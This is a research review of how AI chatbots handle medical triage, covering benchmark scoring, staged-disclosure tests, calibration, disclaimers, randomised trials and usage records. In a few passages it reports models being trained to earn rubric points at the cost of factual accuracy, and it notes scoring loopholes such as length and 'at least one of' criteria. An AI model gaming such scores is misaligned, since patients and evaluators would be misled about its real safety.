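The same model can have very different HealthBench scores depending on the version of the test. In a chart of models from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59.8% on the full test and 31.6% on a subset of hard conversations. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 32.0% on the full test and 0% on the hard subset. On a third version, limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated, all seven models in the chart scored between 82.6% and 92.8%. These models are now out of date, but the differences show why reports of a score should name the version used.

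OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with patient care, documentation or research. GPT-5.4 grades the answers. Onyeije (2026) explains that answers lose 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, which reduces the benefit of writing at length to cover every criterion.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* shows the first published HealthBench Professional scores, which were 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for medical professionals, and answers written by physicians scored 43.7. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as its latest frontier models on a set of health tests that included this one.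 But a clinician's question usually contains the relevant findings already, so a model could do well on the test and still fail to ask a dizzy member of the public about weakness in one arm.

### Objections to the method

OpenAI wrote both tests and uses them to measure and promote its own models. The physicians' criteria can still be valid, and other researchers can check them because OpenAI released them. However, a developer that knows what earns points can train a model to earn them. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now train models on such scores, and cites evidence that this can make answers more complete but less factually accurate. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians' choice of points has no stated rationale and no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

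GPT-4.1, the model used as the grader, agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, but physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 judgements of whether a reply met a criterion, most of them made by two physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of the judgements overall, most often on context seeking (30.0%) and emergency referral (25.8%), and least often on hedging (19.2%).

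Missing information seems to cause much of the explainable disagreement between physicians. They disagreed on 28.0% of judgements when a conversation lacked facts or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the facts were complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Physicians apparently agree more easily on how to answer a question that medicine can't settle than one from a patient who has left something out. Physician agreement is therefore a weaker standard for a model's context-seeking score than for its other scores.

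Scores also depend on which model grades the answers and how the criteria are worded. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that Gemma-4-31B graded more leniently than GPT-4.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, so scores from different graders are not comparable. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined criteria in HealthBench Professional that give full points for meeting "at least one of the following". If such a criterion listed five questions to ask a dizzy patient, a model that asked one would score as well as a model that asked all five. Splitting these criteria into separate items lowered scores by as much as 15.9 points in the affected conversations, but it did not change the ranking of the six models under either of the two graders used.

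The most serious objection for patient safety is that an average score can hide rare, dangerous answers. If a model that normally scores 60% scored zero on 50 of the 5,000 conversations, its overall score would fall by only 0.6 points. Some dangerous errors don't even lower the score of the conversation they occur in. Farrow and colleagues took answers by o3, had another model insert one medical error into each, and scored both versions. A panel made up mostly of doctors and medical students checked a sample and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet the two versions most often got the same score. Counting ties as half a win, the original beat the flawed version 59.9% of the time on HealthBench and about half the time on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per conversation.

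Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench's criteria often cover under-triage, because the physicians who write them expect it, but seldom cover a wrong dose. HealthBench is therefore more useful for judging advice about urgency than its overall detection rate suggests.

### Facts revealed in stages

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) is a test in which the right action changes as the patient reveals more. Its 500 cases are based on medical dialogues and online consultations. GPT-5.5 rewrote each case as patient messages in one to three stages, for a total of 1,059 stages. A doctoral student in public health screened the cases flagged as doubtful, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement.

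At each stage, one of four actions is correct: asking for missing facts, advising self-care or monitoring, recommending non-urgent professional care, or recommending urgent care. When a patient says "I feel dizzy", the chatbot should ask for missing facts. If the patient then reports weakness on one side, it should recommend urgent care. If the patient reports only a skipped meal and a quick recovery, self-care may be enough.

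Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 123 cases, with 269 stages, that they had reserved for testing. The models answered once without any instruction and once with a short safety instruction. The table shows the share of decisions in which the models chose the correct action, averaged across the 11 models.

| Correct action | Stages | No instruction | Short safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
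| Ask for missing facts | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent professional care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models identified described emergencies far more reliably than they identified cases with too little information. When the right response was to ask for more facts, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment, which they did in 282 of 814 decisions without the instruction and 338 with it.

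However, the 19.0% may leave out some replies that asked questions, because the researchers counted a reply that both recommended professional care and asked a question as a recommendation for care. They would therefore have marked "See your doctor this week. When did the dizziness start?" as an error. Hua and colleagues argue that advice given too early can end the exchange before the patient mentions the fact that matters. That worry is reasonable when a chatbot tells someone to monitor the symptoms. It is weaker when the chatbot tells them to see a clinician, who can ask the remaining questions, though the dizzy patient with a weak arm can't safely wait for an appointment.

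The models did better once they had all the facts. In the half of the test cases that Hua and colleagues made public, the models were right 59.2% of the time at the final stage, compared with 46.5% across all stages. With the safety instruction, the figures were 73.9% and 58.4%. The models got every stage right in only 22.0% of cases, or 34.9% with the instruction. A test that supplies all the facts at once would miss the errors models make when they have only some of them.

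CARE-Bench comes close to the test that Fraile Navarro and colleagues called for, in which a patient's replies are written in advance, but it still isn't a conversation. At each stage, the model receives everything the patient has said so far as one message, without its own earlier replies. The patient's next message is the same whatever the model asks, so the model gains no information by asking the right question.

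### What the safety instruction changed

The instruction was to answer briefly and safely, give the appropriate next action, ask questions only when the answers would affect that action, and put any urgent advice first. It raised the overall score of 10 of the 11 models. With it, nine models missed fewer patients who needed professional care but referred more who did not yet need it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, and Gemini Flash Lite improved on both measures.

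GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro had very different profiles. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate without the instruction, then with it.

| Error | GPT-5.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recommend professional care when the patient needed it | 23.3% → 5.5% | 78.8% → 63.7% |
| Recommended professional care needlessly or too early | 43.1% → 56.9% | 6.5% → 14.6% |
| Did not recommend urgent care when the patient needed it | 15.7% → 9.8% | 45.1% → 37.3% |
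| Recommended urgent care needlessly or too early | 18.3% → 16.5% | 2.8% → 6.0% |

For GPT-5.5, the instruction prevented 26 cases of missed care and added 17 needless or early referrals. That result looks favorable partly because more than half of the test stages called for professional care. If only 100 of 1,000 real messages did, the same changes in the rates would prevent about 18 cases of missed care and add about 124 referrals, or about seven for each case prevented. The instruction could still be worthwhile, since many of the extra referrals would be ordinary appointments.

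Gemini Pro seldom referred anyone needlessly, but even with the instruction it failed to recommend urgent care for more than a third of the patients who needed it. Someone choosing a model for its low rate of needless referral would have picked one of the least safe in the test. Missing information doesn't seem to explain these failures. In the public cases, the model's accuracy was lower at the final stage (27.4%), which had the most facts, than across all stages (37.0%).

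The exact rates are uncertain partly because the researchers limited replies to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, which could cut off an answer before its main advice. They estimated that this might have turned a correct answer into an error in up to 14.3% of replies without the instruction and 4.0% with it. Some of the instruction's apparent benefit may therefore have come from shorter answers that fit within the limit.

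GPT-5.5 helped write the cases, was one of the models tested, and classified every reply. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its classifications. One agreed with 95.0% of them and the other with 85.0%, and there was no sign that GPT-5.5 favoured OpenAI's models. Most disagreements concerned replies that were cut short or began with a question, so how often the models asked questions is among the less certain results. How often they recommended urgent care is more certain, because the reviewers agreed with at least 95% of those classifications.

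### Stated confidence

A chatbot that doesn't ask for missing facts could still warn the user that it is unsure, but the evidence so far gives little reason to rely on such warnings. In the psychiatric study described earlier, the models had high confidence in every emergency they missed. A study by You and colleagues found that 2026 models were poorly calibrated in triage decisions.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes models that answer questions about scans and other medical images as also consistently expressing high confidence, even when they are wrong. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested different ways of asking models for a confidence figure, and almost none helped consistently. Asking the model to reason step by step brought little or no benefit. Estimating confidence from repeated answers to the same question worked better than asking the model how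 sure it was. Three different answers in five attempts, for example, indicate uncertainty that the model might not state. But this method takes more computing, and a person who asks once sees only one answer.

These were small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and they answered questions about images, so the results can't show how well a current chatbot judges its confidence about dizziness. But they suggest that telling a model to "say how sure you are" is not enough to make the confidence figure it gives trustworthy.

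### Declining to answer

Machcha and Yerra's team built a benchmark, MedAbstain, to test whether models abstain, or decline to answer, when they should. It uses multiple-choice questions from medical exams and clinical training. The team had GPT-4.1-mini remove details needed to reach the right answer, and they added an option to abstain. For example, if a question about dizziness no longer mentioned that the patient's left arm was weak, there might be nothing left to distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem.

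In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), people reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that the model should have abstained on 77.55% of them. It abstained on only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time. These percentages match a sample of 49 questions, in which the model should have abstained on 38 but abstained on only seven, five of them correctly. With a sample this small, a few different answers would have changed the rates considerably, but the model would still have abstained too rarely.

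Adding the option to abstain made the models less certain, while removing essential facts had a much smaller effect. Their caution so depended more on the format of the question than on whether they had enough information. Using larger models or step-by-step reasoning helped little. Turning on a reasoning mode made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain.

The study included GPT-4.1 and other models that developers have since replaced, so its rates are not current. The CARE-Bench results suggest that the problem has persisted into 2026, since newer models also tend to act on incomplete information. But the two tests reward different behaviour. Abstaining is the best response to an unanswerable exam question, whereas a model in a chat can ask the user for the missing fact. Declining to answer in a chat would leave a person with a possible stroke no better off.

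### The disappearing disclaimer

General disclaimers have become much rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They based the questions on common internet searches and divided them equally among symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Each model answered every question three times between February and April 2025.

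| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the yearly averages depend on which models the researchers included. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and accounts for most of the average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. The audit also reports a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit the study's own breakdown, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash alone added disclaimers to between 26.0% and 68.8% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

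Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, and did not count advice to consult a doctor. A model would therefore score worse on this measure if its answers dropped "I am an AI" and began to include advice to call an ambulance for chest pain. The researchers used the models through developers' interfaces, so they did not capture any warning that a company displays elsewhere on its website. The results describe models available in early 2025, all of which now have successors.

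Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. They argue that people may mistake fluent answers for advice that a clinician has approved. That concern is fair, and the low disclaimer rate for emergency questions (4.8% across all years) is evidence against the idea that models add warnings where the stakes are highest. But a disclaimer only gives users a reason to trust the answer less, which could do harm if the answer is "go to hospital now".

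### When more caution hides the instruction

More hedging does not always make a chatbot safer, because a sentence that appears in every reply, such as "see a doctor if you're worried", gives no information about the person reading it. The 10% risk that the imaginary chatbot gave all ten users had the same problem.

On 20 May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 "I feel dizzy" and asked what to do. The reply began with advice to sit or lie down, avoid driving and sip water. It then said to call 911 or go to emergency care if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of a dozen other signs, from chest pain to loss of coordination. The next paragraph covered which health organisations list those signs, and another covered common harmless causes. The questions that could have shown how urgent the problem was came at the very end.

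Almost every sentence in the reply is defensible, and it rightly lists the danger signs that call for urgent help. But someone dizzy for the first time could reasonably count the dizziness as "new" and call an ambulance. Someone else might read the list of harmless causes, settle on dehydration and stop reading. The reply contains correct advice for both a stroke and a missed meal, but dizzy readers have to work out which advice applies to them.

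Longer answers can also earn more points on a test that rewards completeness, so HealthBench Professional penalizes length. Nobody has shown that shorter answers would lead more people to the right care, and a short answer could be worse if it left out a relevant danger sign. A compromise would be to start with the most important question: "Are you weak on one side, having trouble speaking or having chest pain? If so, call an ambulance now. If not, sit down and tell me when this started."

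## Randomised experiments with patients and the public

In the tests described so far, researchers or other models wrote the messages, and nobody had to act on the replies. A person with symptoms must decide what to type, interpret the answer and choose what to do, and any of these steps can go wrong. Randomised experiments can include all three steps. Researchers choose at random who gets a chatbot, so if the groups make different decisions, the chatbot is the likely cause.

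### People with a chatbot and people without one

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine falling ill at home. Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five dispositions (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance) and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed unanimously on the right disposition for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

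The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups between August and October 2024. All three models date from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, although the way people used the chatbots may still be relevant.

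The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. The table compares the models' answers with those of the people who used them.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
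| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. Control participants were also 1.57 times as likely (1.28 to 1.92) to name a condition from the doctors' list of red flags.

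None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the correct disposition. Across all 2,400 responses, 43.0% (± 2.0 percentage points) were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With 600 responses in each group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. The chatbots did not correct this tendency, but they don't seem to have made it worse. GPT-4o users tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for the three comparisons. The experiment therefore gives no sign that chatbots discouraged people from seeking care they would otherwise have chosen.

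The NHS website, which is free and written for the public, gave the control group a strong alternative to the chatbots. The same chatbots might have compared better in a country where a search leads mostly to adverts and forums, because their benefit depends on the help people would otherwise get.

### Where the exchange broke down

The models could name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but they mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants often left out facts from the scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with a message containing only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those 16 conversations, sometimes in response to a question from the model, but not in the other nine.

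One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked where it hurt. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the chatbot instead suggested indigestion.

The models also made mistakes with the facts users gave them. Two people described the brain bleed to GPT-4o in similar words. One mentioned a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o said it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. The first user left out the sudden onset, which is an important red flag for a bleed. But the first message was still enough to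 justify urgent care, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, as GPT-4o told the second user.

In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused its reply on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number to a participant in the UK.

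The largest loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when roughly half of the participants who saw one left it out of their final answer. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and left the user to choose among them. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

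Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which kept the model from suggesting much else. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Earlier tests showed that models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. But a few participants coped well, including one who noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, redirected the conversation and reached the right answer.

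### Why simulated patients missed the problem

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have one language model play the patient while another gives advice. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations using their own scenarios. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words and ask another model for help.

The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. Their choices of disposition also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario and chatbot differed in their choices.

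The simulated patients scored too high, and their scores barely indicated which scenarios real people would find difficult. For dispositions, a ten-point rise in the simulated patients' score on a scenario went with a rise of only two to three points in the real participants' score. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The models' scores on 236 related questions from medical licensing exams did not predict participants' scores any better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

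Simulated patients probably fail in this way because they are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks outside health. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little of real users' frustration or vagueness, which made the AI systems look more successful than they were. A simulated patient who has read the whole scenario will usually tell the chatbot where the pain is and then follow its advice.

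The 2026 vignette tests that used patient messages written by language models have a similar weakness, because a frightened person may give a less complete account.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the experiment by saying that current ChatGPT models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the study, which the company has retired, and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, The Star reported. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, objected that participants were asking about invented illnesses and might behave differently with their own.

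The first objection is partly right. GPT-4o chose the right disposition in only 64.7% of cases when given every fact, so participants who followed its advice would still have made many mistakes. A more accurate model would raise that percentage, and a model that asked where the pain was would recover some of the missing facts. But the sixfold increase in questions means little without the starting rate. If the old model asked a question in 5% of conversations, the new one would do so in 30%. In the CARE-Bench test described earlier, 2026 models still rarely asked for missing facts when they should have.

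Better medical knowledge in a model also doesn't help a user who reads the right answer and disregards it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better or whether the gap between the models' performance and their users' will widen.

If Goh's objection is right, real patients might do better or worse than the volunteers. Someone with a real pain can say exactly where it is when asked, and has more reason than a volunteer earning £2.25 to read the reply carefully. But that person may be frightened, and has no written summary of the symptoms to copy from.

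A larger Chinese trial used somewhat newer models. According to a copy of its registry entry published by Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned to enrol 6,360 lay people and randomly assigned them to a search engine or to DeepSeek's V3 or R1 model. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, spread evenly over four levels of urgency, and gave a diagnosis and a disposition before and after using the tool. The researchers could therefore measure how much the tool changed each person's answer, which Bean and colleagues could not.

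The trial finished in July 2025, but the registry entry gives no results. According to the entry, the researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the chatbot group who finished in under six. If hurried users make more mistakes, the stricter limit would bias the comparison in the chatbot's favour. The team didn't register the trial until November 2025, so the entry can't show that they set these limits in advance.

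It is therefore unclear whether the gap has closed with the models people use now. Researchers were still studying the 2024 conversations in August 2026, when *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) described how two raters scored the communication skills shown in twelve of them, using a method designed for doctors.

### Can lay people tell a good answer from a bad one?

Participants in the British experiment could not reliably pick the relevant conditions out of a chatbot's suggestions, but they were more confident on average when they chose the correct disposition. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they were no better at choosing a disposition and named fewer relevant conditions.

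*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests why users' satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of answers. Ten lay people and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and rated ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the lay raters liked all three about equally. The lay raters also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete, so training a model on users' ratings alone might make it worse. The result is only suggestive because there were just ten lay raters, whose average age was about 25.

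Zada and colleagues found even less agreement in an older test of GPT-4, as summarised in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. They asked the chatbot open-ended questions with incomplete information, much as people do when diagnosing themselves. Expert and non-expert evaluators agreed on only 34% of its 94 answers. The model is long out of date, but judging an answer without medical training is difficult with other models too.

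*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, reports that participants in experiments intended to follow a chatbot's advice less often than a physician's. They also trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, when they read that the physician had used AI to help with the diagnosis. People may not act as they say they would, though. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Luettgau and colleagues (2025) as showing that a large majority of users follow personal advice from chatbots even when the stakes are high.

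### Warnings more specific than "AI can make mistakes"

A better warning might make users more careful, even if they can't see which answers are wrong. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer at the bottom of the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, showed a health conversation with an inappropriate AI reply and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some cards covered general AI risks and others covered risks specific to health. Half of the versions also explained how language models work, for example that they generate text according to probability. Everyone then looked at the same five scripted conversations, with replies by GPT-5.2, and answered questions about trust.

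The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (0.45 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.24 to 0.66). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. The explanations of how models work had at most a small additional effect, which could be due to chance.

The cards did not significantly change people's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot, although the researchers had expected them to increase it. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them. In written comments, many participants concluded that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One said they had seen nothing wrong with some of the example replies until they read about the problem on the card.

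In the baseline group, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest of when to use them. The cards brought less-informed people's trust closer to that of better-informed people, but only the better-informed became more confident in their decisions. The study measured knowledge with only two questions, and these results come from ten exploratory tests. Only the finding about confidence would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

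As with general disclaimers, lower trust could lead people to ignore good advice as well as false reassurance. The experiment can't show which is more common, because its conversations were about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, not emergencies, and nobody had to act on the advice. Participants also had to spend at least five seconds on every card, a delay that few people with chest pain would tolerate in a real product.

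### A chatbot before the hospital appointment

Chen and colleagues went beyond questionnaires and measured what happened to real patients in a field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, from 2 June to 3 July 2025. A startup built the chatbot on a widely used general-purpose model, adapted it for healthcare and connected it to the hospital's online booking system. Patients given access received a link as soon as they had booked, on average about a day before their visit. They could describe their symptoms and ask questions, and they saw an on-screen reminder that the chatbot did not replace medical advice.

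The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of the 179 physicians to a group whose patients might be offered the chatbot and the other 62 to a group whose patients would not be. They then offered the chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked with the 117. Comparing patients of the same physician gives the effect of the offer. Comparing patients without the chatbot across the two groups of physicians shows whether doctors changed how they treated everyone after seeing patients who had consulted an AI.

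When patients had access to the chatbot, they used it before only 17.1% of visits. At least three-quarters of the recorded conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them.

The chatbot recommended tests more readily than drugs. It added a caution 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 90.8% of the time when it mentioned Traditional Chinese Medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. For example, patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 58.2% of its replies.

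Treatment changed in the same direction. The table shows the effect of offering the chatbot, whether or not the patient used it, among patients of the same physicians.

| Outcome | Average across visits | Effect of the offer, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine prescribed | not stated here | −2.2 |
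| Antibiotics prescribed | not stated here | −1.5 |

Spending on drugs fell and spending on tests rose somewhat, leaving the total about the same. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, the effects on those users were about six times as large. The share of their visits with a prescription fell by 27 percentage points, and the share with a test rose by 16. These are large effects for one exchange of messages, and they may be overestimates. The hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the tool, and if that changed what some non-users asked their doctor, the estimates for users are too high.

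Both effects occurred mainly among physicians who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Patients without access to the chatbot fared the same whichever group their physician was in, and physicians' habits showed no lasting change after the experiment. The chatbot therefore seems to have had its effects through what its users said during consultations.

Patients with access to the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this result was only marginally significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for similarities among patients of the same physician. From October to December 2025, the two groups used outpatient care at similar rates. Prescribing no longer differed between them, but visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a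 test, which was also a marginal result. These findings don't show whether patients' health improved or worsened. Prescribing fewer antibiotics may be beneficial in a country that overuses them, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed.

In a survey that 13% of patients answered, 84.5% of those with access said they would fully follow the physician's advice, compared with about 90% of the others. But hospital records showed no meaningful difference between the groups in whether patients bought the prescribed drugs or completed the tests.

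### How far the hospital result carries over to a chatbot at home

Chen and colleagues also sent the patients' opening messages to six general models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found the same preference for tests over drugs as in the startup's product. The models recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, and recommended drugs without caution in 10% to 56%. GPT-5.5 came closest to the hospital's chatbot overall.

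Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, arguing that models would not differ so much if they simply reflected the medical evidence. The variation suggests that design choices matter, but models can also differ because some reflect the evidence better than others. Caution about recommending antibiotics to a patient nobody has examined is medically sound and also reduces legal risk.

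The setting differs from home use in ways that matter for triage. Every patient had already decided to see a doctor and booked an appointment. The hospital had recommended the chatbot, and a physician could soon correct its mistakes. The experiment left out children and people who walked in without an online booking, who made up about a third of outpatient visits. Nearly half the patients were farmers, and few are likely to have used such tools before.

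Attendance is the outcome most relevant to whether chatbots lead people to skip care. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, and those with chatbot access were no more likely to miss them than those without. Using a chatbot that directs people towards tests and doctors apparently did not make patients less likely to attend visits they had already arranged. Deciding whether to seek care at all comes earlier, and surveys in which people report skipping care address that decision more directly, though with weaker designs.

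A stronger test would be to offer a chatbot to randomly chosen people with new symptoms at home and record where they go next, but this would expose some of them to bad advice during a real emergency. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit that risk. They recommend moving towards more realistic conditions only once chatbots succeed in experiments like theirs.

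## Records of real use and the companies' own measurements

Most volunteers in the randomised experiments asked about invented illnesses, and the patients in Sichuan had already booked an appointment. In everyday conversations, people ask about their own symptoms, and many have not yet decided what to do. The companies that run the chatbots hold most of the records of these conversations and choose what to publish from them.

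### Half a million Copilot conversations

Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues at Microsoft analysed a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from around the world in January 2026, excluding business and school accounts. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States. *Nature Health* published the study, *How people use Copilot for Health*, in April 2026.

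To protect privacy, no researcher read the original conversations. Software removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and a language model wrote a short English summary of each conversation. A classifier then sorted the conversations into 12 categories by purpose. Clinical scientists labelled some conversations that were available for human review, and their labels agreed with the classifier's, but the paper does not report how closely.

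The classifier put 10.9% of health conversations under symptom questions and 8.0% under conditions and ongoing care, which together make up the "nearly one in five" mentioned earlier. This group is much broader than triage, because it includes people asking for an explanation of a scan result or advice on dry skin. New or unexpected symptoms made up about a third of the symptom questions, or 3.6% of all health conversations. Recurring and long-term symptoms made up another 1.6%.

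On these figures, about one health conversation in 20 is about a symptom that might need triage. The true share could be nearly twice that, because in another 4.8% of conversations users asked in general terms about the causes, symptoms and risk factors of diseases, and some of them were probably worried about themselves.

The hypothetical week described earlier assumed 60 million symptom questions, a fifth of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users. A share of 5% would reduce the questions to 15 million and the missed emergencies from 30,000 to 7,500. This adjustment is rough because one company counts conversations and the other counts people.

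### Who asks, and when

One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions was on behalf of someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that these messages may be less accurate or complete. For example, a father describing a toddler's stomach ache can't say exactly where it hurts, even if the chatbot asks good questions.

Symptom questions made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. Part of this rise is due to people doing less studying and paperwork at night, which would raise the share of symptom questions even if their number stayed the same.

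OpenAI's January report had a similar finding. According to Medical Economics, about seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT took place outside typical clinic hours. A clinic that opens from eight to five on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week, and for about 60% of the hours when most people are awake, so seven in ten is close to what we would expect if people asked at a steady rate throughout the week. Even so, most users can't simply phone their doctor to check the answer.

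According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey*, Wyoming, Oregon, Montana, South Dakota and Vermont ranked highest for healthcare messages from "hospital deserts". People in hospital deserts probably have a long way to travel if the chatbot advises going to hospital.

### What the Copilot records leave out

The Copilot study did not assess whether the answers were right. The summaries recorded the topic and purpose of each conversation, which is not enough to tell whether a reply missed a red flag. The researchers also could not see whether users went on to get care. The closest evidence is the roughly 1.3% of conversations that were searches for a nearby clinic or specialist, but the published figures don't show how many of those users had asked about a symptom first.

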